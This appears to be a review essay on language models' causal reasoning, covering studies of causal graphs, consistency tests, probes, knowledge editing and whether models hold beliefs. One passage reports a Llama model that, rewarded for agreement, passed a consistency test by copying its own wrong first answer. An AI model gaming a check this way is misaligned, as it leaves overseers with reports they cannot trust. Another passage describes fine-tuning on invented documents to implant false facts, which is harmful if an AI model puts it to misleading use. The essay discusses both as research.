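Language models appear much better at identifying the direction of causation when the question assumes that two variables are causally linked. In early work on GPT-4 and its predecessors, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models were good at deciding which of two variables was the cause.

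In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, Tench and Demeester (2026) asked GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, separately about the direction and existence of causal relationships. They ran eight causal discovery programs on the same data and consulted the model when the programs disagreed. In one kind of question, they told the model to assume a causal relationship and asked for its direction. In the other, they asked whether there was a plausible causal relationship, direct or indirect.

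| Reference graph | Direction correct | Existence correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 100% | 68.4% |
| Sports (football results) | 100% | 91.7% |
| Property (investment) | 83.9% | 43.9% |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 82.8% | 52.2% |
| SimSUM (respiratory disease) | 100% | 76.0% |
| Average | 93.3% | 66.4% |

Random guessing would get about half of the direction questions right, so 93.3% is impressive. The existence questions were presumably harder than average, because they covered only links that at most half of the programs had found. The direction questions also came with hints, such as that totals are effects of the things they add up. For the Alarm graph, the model was told that measurements can't cause the bodily states they measure.

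The wording of the question plausibly explains the difference from the results of Kumar and colleagues. Someone asked only "Does respiratory disease cause lung damage?" may think of a way it could and say yes. The better answer is easier to see when they are given both directions and told that one is right.

Models can still get the direction wrong when a question puts both directions side by side. Kumar and colleagues used three-option questions that did this, and on Munin1 the four models they tested gave the wrong direction for 17% to 30% of the published links that the models detected. About 73% of Munin1's arrows ran from the first-named variable to the second, so a model that always chose the first-named variable as the cause would have been wrong about 27% of the time. Most of the models therefore showed little sign of knowing the direction on that graph.

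### Two medical graphs

*LLMs for Causal Reasoning in Medicine* (Mathur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tests six models, including GPT-4o, against two causal graphs drawn by medical experts. One covers 13 variables related to complications in first pregnancies, such as age, smoking and pre-eclampsia. The other covers eight variables related to brain injury in children whose blood is being oxygenated by a machine. The models answered questions about each pair of variables and also drew each whole graph from a list of all its variables.

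| Model | Pregnancy: pairs | Pregnancy: whole graph | Life support: pairs | Life support: whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 23 (6) | 17 (9) | 6 (1) | 4 (4) |
| DeepSeek | 23 (10) | 21 (10) | 9 (7) | 6 (6) |
| Gemini | 32 (21) | 16 (9) | 21 (18) | 9 (9) |
| GPT-4o | 25 (15) | 20 (5) | 9 (6) | 8 (6) |
| LLaMA | 45 (41) | 26 (11) | 24 (23) | 14 (13) |
| OpenBioLLM | 43 (38) | 32 (22) | 23 (22) | 9 (5) |

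The main figures are structural Hamming distances, and those in brackets show how many of the model's arrows are absent from the experts' graph. Every model came closer to the experts' graph when it drew the whole graph than when it was asked about pairs, and all except Claude also had fewer extra arrows. Claude was different because it affirmed few arrows when asked about pairs.

The perfect-expert argument predicts this improvement, since a model given every variable can leave out the shortcuts. But the different instructions in the example prompts could also have helped. The pairwise prompt requires a one-word answer, while the whole-graph prompt instructs the model to think carefully and explain each arrow.

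Babakov and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o on graphs of up to ten variables. Pairwise questions produced 1.49 false arrows for every real one and missed 18% of the real arrows. Seeing the full list of variables made the model more selective, so a single request for the whole graph produced only 0.26 false arrows for every real one but missed 39% of the real arrows.

Extra arrows increase a graph's distance from the experts' graph, but they don't always lead to wrong conclusions about the effect of an intervention. Mathur and colleagues also counted these wrong conclusions for each graph. DeepSeek's whole graph for life support had six extra arrows but led to no wrong conclusions, because it included all the real arrows and its extra ones didn't conflict with their order. Claude's graph was closer to the experts', with a distance of 4, but led to five wrong conclusions.

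The experts' graphs contain the causal relationships they know of, and research in their fields continues. Mathur and colleagues consider some of the extra arrows plausible, such as a direct effect of low blood pressure on brain injury. They recommend using models for a first draft that data and experts then correct. Such a draft would have been a good start for the pregnancy graph. Five of the six models came clearly closer to the experts' graph than three statistical programs did using data on 3,856 women. The programs' distances from it averaged 32 to 34. The exception among the models was OpenBioLLM, which had extra training on medical text.

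### Graphs the models have already seen

Many reference graphs have been on public websites for years, so a model may reproduce one from memory. Babakov and colleagues devised an audit to detect this. They give the model only the source of a graph and ask it to list the variables. Kumar and colleagues used a version that also gives the model a description of the subject. If the number of variables listed is within 15% of the true number and the list covers more than 85% of the real ones, the researchers flag the graph and ask the model to draw its arrows.

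GPT-4o could list the variables of three of the 35 benchmark graphs from memory. On the two small ones, it made 0.06 errors per real arrow, compared with 0.80 on other graphs of similar size. On the third, the 37-variable Alarm graph, it listed nearly all the variables but got many of the arrows wrong, and it did worse than on other graphs of that size.

Kumar and colleagues audited 72 combinations of model and graph and flagged five, all involving AsiaM. Llama 3.3 70B came within one edit of reproducing the whole graph. The audit flagged four of the five larger models but only one of the seven smaller ones, so memory may explain part of the larger models' big advantage on AsiaM. The audit can also miss cases. It did not flag Llama 3.1 70B, which listed all seven AsiaM variables, because the model also listed three others.

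Memorizing a particular graph is a problem only because it makes the model look more knowledgeable about other subjects than it is. A model that learned from medical articles that smoking causes lung cancer has the kind of knowledge the test is meant to measure. The audit can't cleanly separate memory of a graph from knowledge of its subject, because a model that knows a lot about lung disease might guess most of the variables in a small graph about it.

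### Reference graphs reflect modelling choices

Some answers count as errors only because of choices made in building the graph. In the Alarm graph, a kinked breathing tube has no effect on a pulmonary shunt, in which blood passes through the lungs without picking up oxygen. Tench and Demeester point out that it is reasonable to expect a kinked tube to contribute to a shunt by impairing ventilation.

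Other graphs contain arrows that aren't causal in the ordinary sense. Tench and Demeester excluded a graph about violent offenders from their test because many of its arrows run from evidence to what it indicates, including one from violence to age. A model that correctly rejected such an arrow would score lower on recall, and if it affirmed the reverse arrow, it would appear to have confused cause and effect.

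Experts can also disagree. Kumar and colleagues had only one published graph for each subject and no estimate of how closely a second group of experts would agree with it. Even a low rate of mistaken omissions could matter, because the graphs have far more absent arrows than present ones. If 1% of the absent arrows in the six graphs should have been included, about 409 arrows would be added to the 494 published.

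Omissions on that scale would change the recall figures a lot, but they wouldn't explain most of the false arrows. On average, a run of one model with one prompt produced about 11,900 false arrows across the six graphs. If all 409 missing arrows were among them, about 11,500 would still be false.

A better comparison would use several graphs of the same variables, drawn independently by different experts. If the experts' graphs differed from one another by 20 edits on average, a model whose graph differed from theirs by an average of 22 would be doing nearly as well as an expert. The graphs would also show which arrows all the experts accept, and a model's errors on those would be hard to excuse.

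### Whether more consistent claims are more accurate

Without a reference graph, a researcher has to judge a model's claims by other signs, such as the model's confidence or the stability of its answers. Kumar and colleagues compared four such signs by measuring how often a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The rate expected by chance is 50%.

| Sign of reliability | Smaller models | Larger models |
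|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model stated | 36% | 45% |
| Probability the model gave to its answer | 61% | 58% |
| Agreement among the five prompts | 66% | 77% |
| Agreement among models | 69% | 70% |

Stated confidence did worse than chance, but the wording of the prompts may partly explain this. Three of them asked for the model's confidence "that A directly causes B". A model that confidently answered no could reasonably have written 5%, which the researchers would have recorded as very low confidence in a correct answer.

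The calibration results support this explanation. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. On the COVID graph, when the prompt gave definitions and asked for confidence that A directly causes B, Qwen3 8B's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by roughly 80 percentage points. It was right about 93% of the time, so its stated confidence must have averaged little more than 10%. When the prompt asked for reasoning and simply for "confidence", the gap fell to about 11 points. The model's high confidence in false arrows is not affected by this problem, because a yes answer gets the same number under both readings of the question.

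Agreement did better than stated confidence on all six graphs, for both groups of models. Kumar and colleagues report that none of the differences between the four signs was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with six graphs and six comparisons, the smallest possible corrected p-value was 0.1875, so no result could have been significant. The evidence for agreement is somewhat stronger than the lack of significance suggests, although six graphs is a small sample.

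Agreement across prompts also helps in choosing which arrows to keep. When the researchers kept only the arrows that at least four of the five prompts supported, the larger models' precision rose from 25% to 33%. Two thirds of the arrows they kept were still absent from the reference graphs, though some of these were presumably indirect links, which a model could reasonably affirm every time.

Baldo and colleagues rely on the same idea when they build causal orders from answers that stay fairly stable when the questions are reworded. In tests with GPT-4.1 nano, their method made the fewest ordering errors of any method on seven of 12 graphs, or eight when the data given to the competing statistical programs were non-linear. This shows that fairly stable answers contain useful information about order, but not that more stable answers were more accurate, because the researchers didn't compare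 the accuracy of stable and unstable answers in those tests.

All this evidence concerns self-consistency. The link between global consistency and accuracy is harder to find, but Mathur and colleagues provide some data on it. They counted the arrows they had to delete from each graph to remove its cycles. On the life-support graph with pairwise questions, the models that needed more deletions were also further from the experts:

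| Model | Arrows before deletion | Deleted to remove cycles | Final distance from the experts' graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 13 | 1 | 9 |
| Gemini | 35 | 13 | 21 |
| OpenBioLLM | 43 | 17 | 23 |
| LLaMA | 46 | 20 | 24 |

The match is perfect, but the number of arrows could fully explain it. A model that answers yes to most questions will produce more cycles and more false arrows, even if neither causes the other. The pregnancy graph shows that a model can draw many false arrows without creating a cycle. Gemini drew 40 arrows there with no cycles, and 21 of them were absent from the experts' graph.

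The evidence is better for probabilities. In Potash's tests of current models, described in the previous section, the least coherent answers were several times as far from the truth as the most coherent ones. But the questions supplied all the relevant facts, so they tested the models' ability to calculate more than their knowledge of the world.

The answers that Kumar and colleagues collected could support a more direct test for causal claims. For each model, a researcher could compare the precision of the arrows it affirmed in only one direction with that of the arrows it affirmed in both. In a reference graph without cycles, at most half of the arrows affirmed in both directions can be right, so contradiction guarantees some errors. It is still unknown whether a model's uncontradicted claims are right more often than its overall error rate would predict. The researcher should make the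 comparison separately for each graph and prompt, so that a general tendency to say yes doesn't produce the result by itself.

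## Whether stated causal claims guide a model's other answers

A language model could produce causal claims that fit together, and even match the experts' graph, without using them in its other answers. For example, it might claim that exercise lowers the risk of diabetes but ignore this when asked to plan a diabetes prevention programme. A claim guides the model's other answers if changing the claim would change those answers.

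A model's other answers can agree with its causal claims without being guided by them. The model may have learned from separate texts that exercise prevents diabetes and that prevention programmes include exercise, and repeat both. Shared mistakes are more informative. If a model wrongly claims that exercise has no effect on diabetes and also leaves exercise out of a prevention programme, the two answers probably have a common source, because few texts would teach it both mistakes.

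Researchers have used five kinds of test, and not all of the results concern causal claims:

| Test | What a pass would look like | What the results concern |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claim from the model's internal state | Changing the state changes the answer | Causal claims in short stories |
| Ask about interventions | The predictions match the model's own causal graph | Mostly maths and code problems |
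| Supply information that conflicts with a stored link | The model uses the new link and keeps its other knowledge | Causal claims |
| Change one claim by editing or training | Its consequences change and unrelated claims don't | Mostly facts in general |
| Offer choices | One degree of belief predicts all the choices | Beliefs in general, and some forecasts of experiments |

### Reading a claim from the hidden state

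Before a model produces a word, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small, separate program that researchers train to predict something from a hidden state, such as whether the right answer to a question is yes.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, probed nine older models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained the probe only on stories that agree with common sense, then tested it on 80 questions about stories whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The probe recovered the answer that the story supported at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers to the same questions were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

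Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right answer but revert to common sense when they reply. The claim that they revert to common sense doesn't fit the figures very well, because a model that always followed common sense would get all of these questions wrong, and the models got only half wrong. Two of the models answered yes to all 80 questions. One Qwen model did little better on stories that agreed with common sense (54% correct) than on stories that contradicted it (49%).

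The yes-or-no format seems to cause much of the trouble. Another Qwen model of the same size was right 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between an arrow from the first event to the second and the reverse arrow, but only 26.3% of the time when asked whether one event caused the other.

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information, but its results can be misread. A flexible probe might find a pattern even in meaningless labels, so Ding and Zhang also trained probes on random labels. These scored 64% to 69%, well below the probes trained on the real labels.

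It is harder to establish what the information is about. The training questions came in pairs that asked about the same two events in opposite directions, so a probe could have learned to detect the question's format instead of the causal direction. Ding and Zhang acknowledge this and rely on a stricter set of items, in which two events might have a direct causal link, a common cause or only a correlation. A probe of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model classified all of these correctly, but the model also answered them all correctly, so the items that best support the probe show no gap between the model's internal state and its answers. The probe was also sensitive to wording, averaging 67.2% accuracy when the researchers trained it on one wording and tested it on another.

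A probe can't establish that the model uses the information. For that, researchers have to change the hidden state and see what happens. Ding and Zhang tried three changes on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

- **Erasing the direction.** They removed the part of the hidden state that distinguishes a causal question from its reverse. The difference between the model's predicted next words for the two questions shrank by 96%. Removing a random direction had almost no effect.
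- **Pushing along the direction.** This changed accuracy on the 80 questions by at most 2.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.
- **Swapping the whole state.** They took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and copied in the full state from a matching common-sense question. This corrected 57% of the answers.

The first result suggests that the model uses the direction, but the second shows that the direction doesn't act as a switch for the answer. The third result is weaker than it looks because, with only two possible answers, a coin toss would correct half of the mistakes. The swap also took place at layer 27 of 28, so it came close to replacing the answer itself.

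### Predicting the results of interventions

If a model uses its causal graph, its predictions about interventions should follow from that graph. In the earlier numerical example, the total effect of exercise on diabetes risk was −0.32, of which −0.12 came through weight. A model that gives these figures should predict, in a new conversation, that the effect of exercise would be only −0.20 if a drug kept everyone's weight fixed.

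Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a related test called double counterfactual consistency. It has three steps:

1. The model answers an ordinary question.
2. It changes something in the question and answers the new version.
3. It writes a second change that undoes the first, and answers again.

The model passes if its first and third answers agree. In one example, a shop sold 40 televisions, of which a quarter were smart TVs, an eighth were analogue and the rest were OLED. Microsoft's Phi-4 correctly answered that 25 were OLED. It then added a hypothetical promotion that sold five more smart TVs without changing the total, which left 20 OLED sets. When it removed the promotion, it got 25 again.

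Lin and colleagues tested six fairly small models. On school maths problems, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent. On questions about short computer programs, the pattern was generally reversed, and on competition maths both scores were low. The researchers also resampled until the first and third answers agreed, which took 3.97 attempts on average. If attempts at the same question are independent, the average rate of agreement was at least 25%.

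An advantage of the test is that it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But it compares only the first and third answers, so a wrong prediction in the second step, the one about an intervention, doesn't affect the result. The model also writes all three answers in one response, so it can pass by copying the first. A small Llama model did this after the researchers deliberately trained it for too long with agreement as the reward. It repeated its first answer, which was wrong, even though its reasoning supported a different one.

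A model can also fail without making a wrong prediction. In another example, Phi-4 calculated that a child's new tube of toys contained 14 bouncy balls, given a total of 62 toys. It changed the total to 70 and got 22. When it restored the total, it also reduced the number of stuffed animals from eight to six, and got 16. All three answers are correct for the questions as Phi-4 wrote them, so its only mistake was in how it undid the change.

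These are maths and code problems, so the scores are weak evidence about causal claims about the world. To adapt the test, a researcher could write the changes, ask each question in a separate conversation, and score the middle answer against the model's own claims. In the exercise example, the three answers should be −0.32, −0.20 and −0.32.

### Information that conflicts with a stored link

A model's stored causal claims can also influence answers they shouldn't. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) gave models short stories built from a chain of causes, then asked whether one event caused another. One chain ran from an art exhibition to a wine tasting to a charity fundraiser.

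GPT-4o did well when a story mentioned causes before their effects. When the story began with the final effect and worked backwards, accuracy fell, and it fell further as the causal chains grew longer. The model often treated the event mentioned first as the cause. Instructions to reason step by step didn't solve the problem.

The researchers also used real causal claims from web pages and separated those that agreed with the model's existing knowledge from those that conflicted with it, such as a chain leading from streambank erosion to higher prices. Besides asking direct questions, they had the model extract a causal graph from each story and read the answers off the graph.

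| Stories | Direct question | Direct question with step-by-step reasoning | Model's own graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by a model, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Sentences from the web, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Sentences from the web, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

This comes close to testing whether a model's answers follow from its own graph. In the last row, the graph was correct for 93.2% of the pairs and the direct answers were correct for 52.1%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 41% of the pairs. In the stories told backwards, the graph's advantage disappeared when Yamin and colleagues gave the model both the story and its own graph and asked again.

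However, the graph task was easier than the direct questions, because the models only had to put the events in order along a chain. The task assumed that every event affects all the later ones, whereas a direct question also allows the answer that there is no effect. That answer is sometimes defensible for chains assembled from unrelated web pages, because A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C.

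In the stories written by a model, accuracy on direct questions was 33 points lower when the story conflicted with what the model had learned. Stored causal claims can apparently override what the model has just read. Falling back on remembered facts is a failure to follow the story, but it is also evidence that stored claims affect the model's answers.

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested whether models could combine a new causal link with causal links they had already stored. They told GPT-4o and GPT-5 to assume a premise, then asked a yes-or-no question.

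| Premise | Example | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a stored link | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds a link | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain makes deserts expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | about 50% |
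| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | high |

Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on added links to about 90%, but barely helped with contradictions. Some of the contradictory questions may not have a clear answer, though, because they don't specify which ordinary facts still hold. For example, if excessive rain made deserts expand, cacti would have more room, but too much water would still kill them.

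The difficulty may come from how developers train models rather than from a basic limit of the models. Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on invented facts. When they introduced contradictory premises only at the end of training, the models learned shortcuts, such as repeating whatever the premise mentioned. When they mixed such premises into the original training, accuracy approached 100%.

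### Changing one claim and checking its consequences

The most direct way to test whether a model's other answers depend on a claim is to change the claim. If researchers trained a model to believe that exercise has no effect on weight, its estimate of the total effect of exercise on diabetes should move from −0.32 to −0.20. Its estimate of the effect of weight on diabetes and its claims about smoking should not change. If the total stayed at −0.32, it would not have depended on the claim about weight. If it went to zero, the training would also have removed the effect of exercise that does not go through weight.

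*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) describes the general principle that if one internal state is a common cause of many answers, changing that state should change all the answers that depend on it and no others.

Most research on these "ripple effects" concerns ordinary facts. If an edit changes a footballer's team, it should also change the model's answer about who coaches the player, but not its answer about the player's nationality. A standard benchmark, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 such edits. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), early methods that changed a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) updated fewer than half of the related facts correctly.

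*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error for five editing methods on GPT-J, a small model from 2021.

| Editing method | Related facts updated correctly | Facts wrongly disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
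| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

On average, after an edit, a fact that should have stayed the same was about as likely to change as a related fact was to update correctly. This is a clear failure, but the editing methods may have caused it. If an edit damages the model or reaches only some of the places where it stores a fact, the result doesn't show how the model's original beliefs were connected.

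A different method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on many invented articles, textbooks and news stories in which the new claim is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 40,000 documents per claim to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then left the fact unmentioned and asked about its consequences, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs or the bakery's budget for maintaining ovens. They also set practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

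The trained models generally used the false fact in all three kinds of task, unless it was blatantly false. Models that were simply told the fact in the prompt also used it, but they tended to abandon it when challenged. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to apply the fact to these more distant consequences, although the method did fairly well on related facts in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

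These results suggest that a claim can guide many other answers if the model learns it in roughly the way it learned everything else. However, Slocum and colleagues based the documents on detailed descriptions of a world where the fact was true, including some of its consequences. The model may have read some of these consequences instead of working them out. A stricter test would remove every document that mentions a consequence covered by the test questions.

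Even a deeply implanted fact can leave a model inconsistent. One model learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, and used the false law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that a probe can still rank the true fact above the false one after this kind of training. A researcher who changes a causal claim should therefore check whether the old claim still affects some answers.

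Newer training can also make models more likely to reason from a false fact in the prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models trained this way did so on questions about causal consequences nearly as often as models trained on the fact itself. However, they gave up the fact more easily when challenged, and the method worked less well for events after the model's training data ended.

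### Whether beliefs predict choices

A belief should also affect what a model recommends or does. Smolin and Wilder test this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by asking nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. The uncertain fact in each case was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average outcome.

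Three of the 16 questions asked how likely the uncertain fact was. The other 13 asked for a decision. For example, one asked whether to screen a patient if the threshold for screening was a 10% chance of disease, and another asked whether to accept a bet that paid nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. These two questions should get the same answer, because the bet breaks even at 10%. A model that puts the patient's chance of disease at 15% should say yes to both, but should refuse a bet that pays only four points, which breaks even at 20%.

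Smolin and Wilder assumed that one number, *z*, represents the model's degree of belief about each case. The probability that the model says yes to decision *j* depends on *z* as follows:

log odds of yes = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × log odds of *z*

Here α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* describe how the model responds to that kind of question, and β*ⱼ* must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. They estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated it from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers.

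For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often responded differently to equivalent questions, for example by requiring a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one didn't improve the predictions.

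One number could predict many answers even if none of them depended on a shared belief. For example, a model might rate older patients as more likely to be ill and separately recommend screening them, so that both answers depend on age. Smolin and Wilder provide some evidence against this. They had two models reason about the same case several times and answer the questions after each attempt. Answers generally predicted one another better when they followed the same piece of reasoning, although the patient's age never changed. But the reasoning was still in the prompt, so the answers may have been based on that text rather than on a stored belief.

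Reasoning also brought actions closer to beliefs in a simple game. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, move around a grid to collect a key and open a door. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position with probes and its values from its past moves. They calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

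The exact size of that gap is uncertain, because the estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's choices among four moves before reasoning and 45% after. The failure is clearer in three individual examples, where the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. Inserting reasoning from another decision redirected the model's moves, but changing its hidden states gave little control over them, much as in *Causal Tongue-Tie*.

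Training can also change a model's choices. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), after being told that an answer was wrong, models that had learned a negative belief were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop than models that had learned the positive counterpart. Some other effects, such as lower trust, appeared with negative beliefs of any kind, so a general shift toward negativity may explain part of the change.

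Of these choices, only those about social science experiments depend on causal claims, because they concern the effect of a treatment that researchers assigned at random. Each case involves a different experiment, so the results don't show whether a belief about one effect guides choices about another. To test that, a researcher could ask a model how exercise affects weight and how weight affects diabetes, then have it divide a health budget among programmes in a new conversation. If the model's causal beliefs guide its choices, training it to deny that exercise affects weight should make it spend less on exercise, but not on diets that reduce weight.

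## What consistency shows about belief and understanding

Suppose a language model answers hundreds of causal questions about exercise, weight and diabetes in separate conversations, and all its answers fit a single causal model. One explanation is that it draws on the same internal picture of how these things affect each other each time. If so, it seems fair to say that the language model believes its claims, and perhaps that it understands the subject. How far consistency supports this conclusion depends on what else could have made the answers consistent.

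### Other ways to be consistent

The model may affirm nearly every causal claim, which would produce a dense graph that passes most tests as long as it has no cycles. Counting the graph's arrows is an easy way to check for this.

Answers may also be consistent because a procedure removed the conflicts. For example, in *BeliefBank* (2021), a program stored a language model's answers and flipped those that clashed badly with others, such as the answer that a swallow is a fish. It also put stored answers into later prompts. *BeliefBank* attributes the more consistent beliefs to the overall system, of which the language model is only one part. Likewise, when a program deletes the cycles from a statement graph, the resulting consistency belongs to the model and the program together.

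Consistent training text is harder to rule out as the source of a model's consistency. A model that repeated good medical articles would be consistent without comparing any two claims.

Trends across models could be explained either by beliefs or by repetition of training text. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that larger models pass checks of belief consistency more often, and treats this as evidence that models have beliefs. But larger models probably remember more of their training text, so the same trend would appear if they were only repeating it. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) found that Mistral models trained to follow instructions were about as coherent as versions without this training. This suggests that their coherence came mostly from learning to predict text, which fits either explanation.

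### The causal parrots argument

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea of repetition into a general theory of how language models answer causal questions. It starts from the puzzle that language models often answer these questions correctly, even though they learn from text without running experiments. This is puzzling because, under the causal hierarchy theorem, observations can't settle what causes what without causal assumptions.

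Their solution is that the text already contains the causal assumptions. They illustrate this with the finding that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because wealth increases both. In a simplified version, three fair coins decide each country's outcomes. A country eats a lot of chocolate if the first coin (wealth) and the second both land heads, and it has many laureates if the first and third both land heads.

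A quarter of these countries have many laureates, but among those that eat a lot of chocolate, half do. If someone made a country eat more chocolate, its chance of having many laureates would still be a quarter. The figures for chocolate and laureates alone can't show this, because they would look the same if chocolate produced laureates. A person who has read that wealth explains both can work it out immediately.

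Zečević and colleagues call a process that generates such statements a "meta" causal model, because its variables are facts about another causal model. A language model can learn which of these statements tend to go with which questions. It can then use these "correlations of causal facts" to answer a question about an intervention correctly without data on any country. The researchers conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce its training error.

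The argument that models parrot their training text is powerful because it explains their failures as well as their successes. The text contains false causal claims, so a model that parrots it will repeat some of them. The argument also fits the finding by Feng and colleagues that models answer more accurately about causal relations that their training text mentions more often. On this account, a model's causal claims are consistent because its sources agree.

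Proving the conjecture would require identifying the process that produced the causal facts in the text, showing that repeating those facts minimizes training error, and showing that models do repeat them. Zečević and colleagues consider the first two steps infeasible, or at least extremely difficult, and test only the third.

Some of their results count against a strict reading of the conjecture. They gave models short chains of premises and asked whether one event caused another. Five questions used real events, such as melting poles and rising seas, and six used only invented words, such as "Quab" and "Wahrg". GPT-3 answered three of the five real questions correctly but none of the six invented ones, as one would expect from a model that only repeats its training text. GPT-4 answered four of the real questions and all six invented ones correctly.

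Eleven questions are very few, and the general pattern of inference surely appeared in GPT-4's training text. But that text could not have included what Quabs cause, so GPT-4 was applying a familiar pattern to unfamiliar words, which is different from reciting a fact.

Zečević and colleagues also cite the theorem as a reason language models can't be causal at all. That seems wrong by their own argument, because the theorem covers data without causal assumptions, and text is full of causal assumptions and reports of experiments.

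### Learning from what others say

The obvious reply is that people also repeat causal claims they learned from others. Hardly anyone who knows that smoking causes lung cancer has studied the data, and most doctors learned from books and colleagues that exercise helps prevent diabetes. If secondhand knowledge doesn't count for a language model, it shouldn't count for people either.

Zečević and colleagues accept part of this. They note that people simply recall that higher places are colder, without looking at measurements. They formally define a model as causal with respect to a question if it can give the right fact about the intervention, wherever that fact came from. But they distinguish this knowledge from understanding, which they attribute to someone who works out the effect of altitude from temperature readings but not to someone who only reads about it.

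That standard for understanding is too strict, since most doctors would fail it on most medical subjects. A better way to tell a doctor from a parrot is to check whether they can use the fact to make predictions and spot conflicting claims. Neither requires having collected the original data.

The comparison with people has limits, though. A doctor's lifetime of pushing, dropping and heating things may be part of why they can understand a report about causes. In Potash's tests, current models worked out the effect of slow charging from counts of batteries, so Zečević and colleagues' further objection that language models can't process measurements is out of date.

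A related objection is that a language model can't believe anything because all it does is predict words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with the way it achieves that goal. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but people track the truth in many areas because it is useful. A model might likewise track what causes what because that helps it predict text.

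A consistency test could help to separate repetition from reasoning if the model's training text is public, as it is for OLMo:

1. Find chains where the text often states that A causes B and that B causes C, but never mentions A and C together.
2. Ask the model whether A affects C.
3. Ask the same question about equally familiar pairs with no such chain between them.

A model that answers yes to the first kind of pair much more often has probably combined two facts. Without the third step, a model that always answers yes would pass. The search would also have to catch paraphrases, which is difficult.

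### People are inconsistent too

A model that fails the consistency tests may still have beliefs. The human annotators mentioned earlier drew cycles of causes, and people's probabilities often don't add up, but nobody concludes that these people believe nothing. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) recounts how an audience member objected to the word "beliefs" for language models, and the speaker replied that it isn't clear that people's beliefs are consistent either. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) points out that many strict definitions of belief would exclude beliefs that people really hold.

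This doesn't excuse unlimited inconsistency. Human inconsistency usually has a pattern, but if a model says half the time that exercise affects diabetes and half the time that it doesn't, with no pattern to its answers, it has no belief on the question.

The philosopher David Lewis wrote that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. As with the three answers about exercise, any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three can't. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) discusses the example in detail.

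Egan describes how such a person might behave. On Nassau Street, he points at right angles to the street when someone asks him the way north. On the train, he points along the tracks. He acts on a different consistent picture of the town in each place, and never as though Princeton were geometrically impossible. Lewis called such a set of beliefs fragmented, and Egan compares it to an atlas from which a person selects different maps.

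Fragments can also explain why someone knows a fact only when asked in a certain way. In another of Egan's examples, Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but if someone asks whether it was Gretl, she says yes at once. Similarly, one Qwen language model in Ding and Zhang's study nearly always chose the right direction between two events, but was usually wrong when asked whether one event caused the other.

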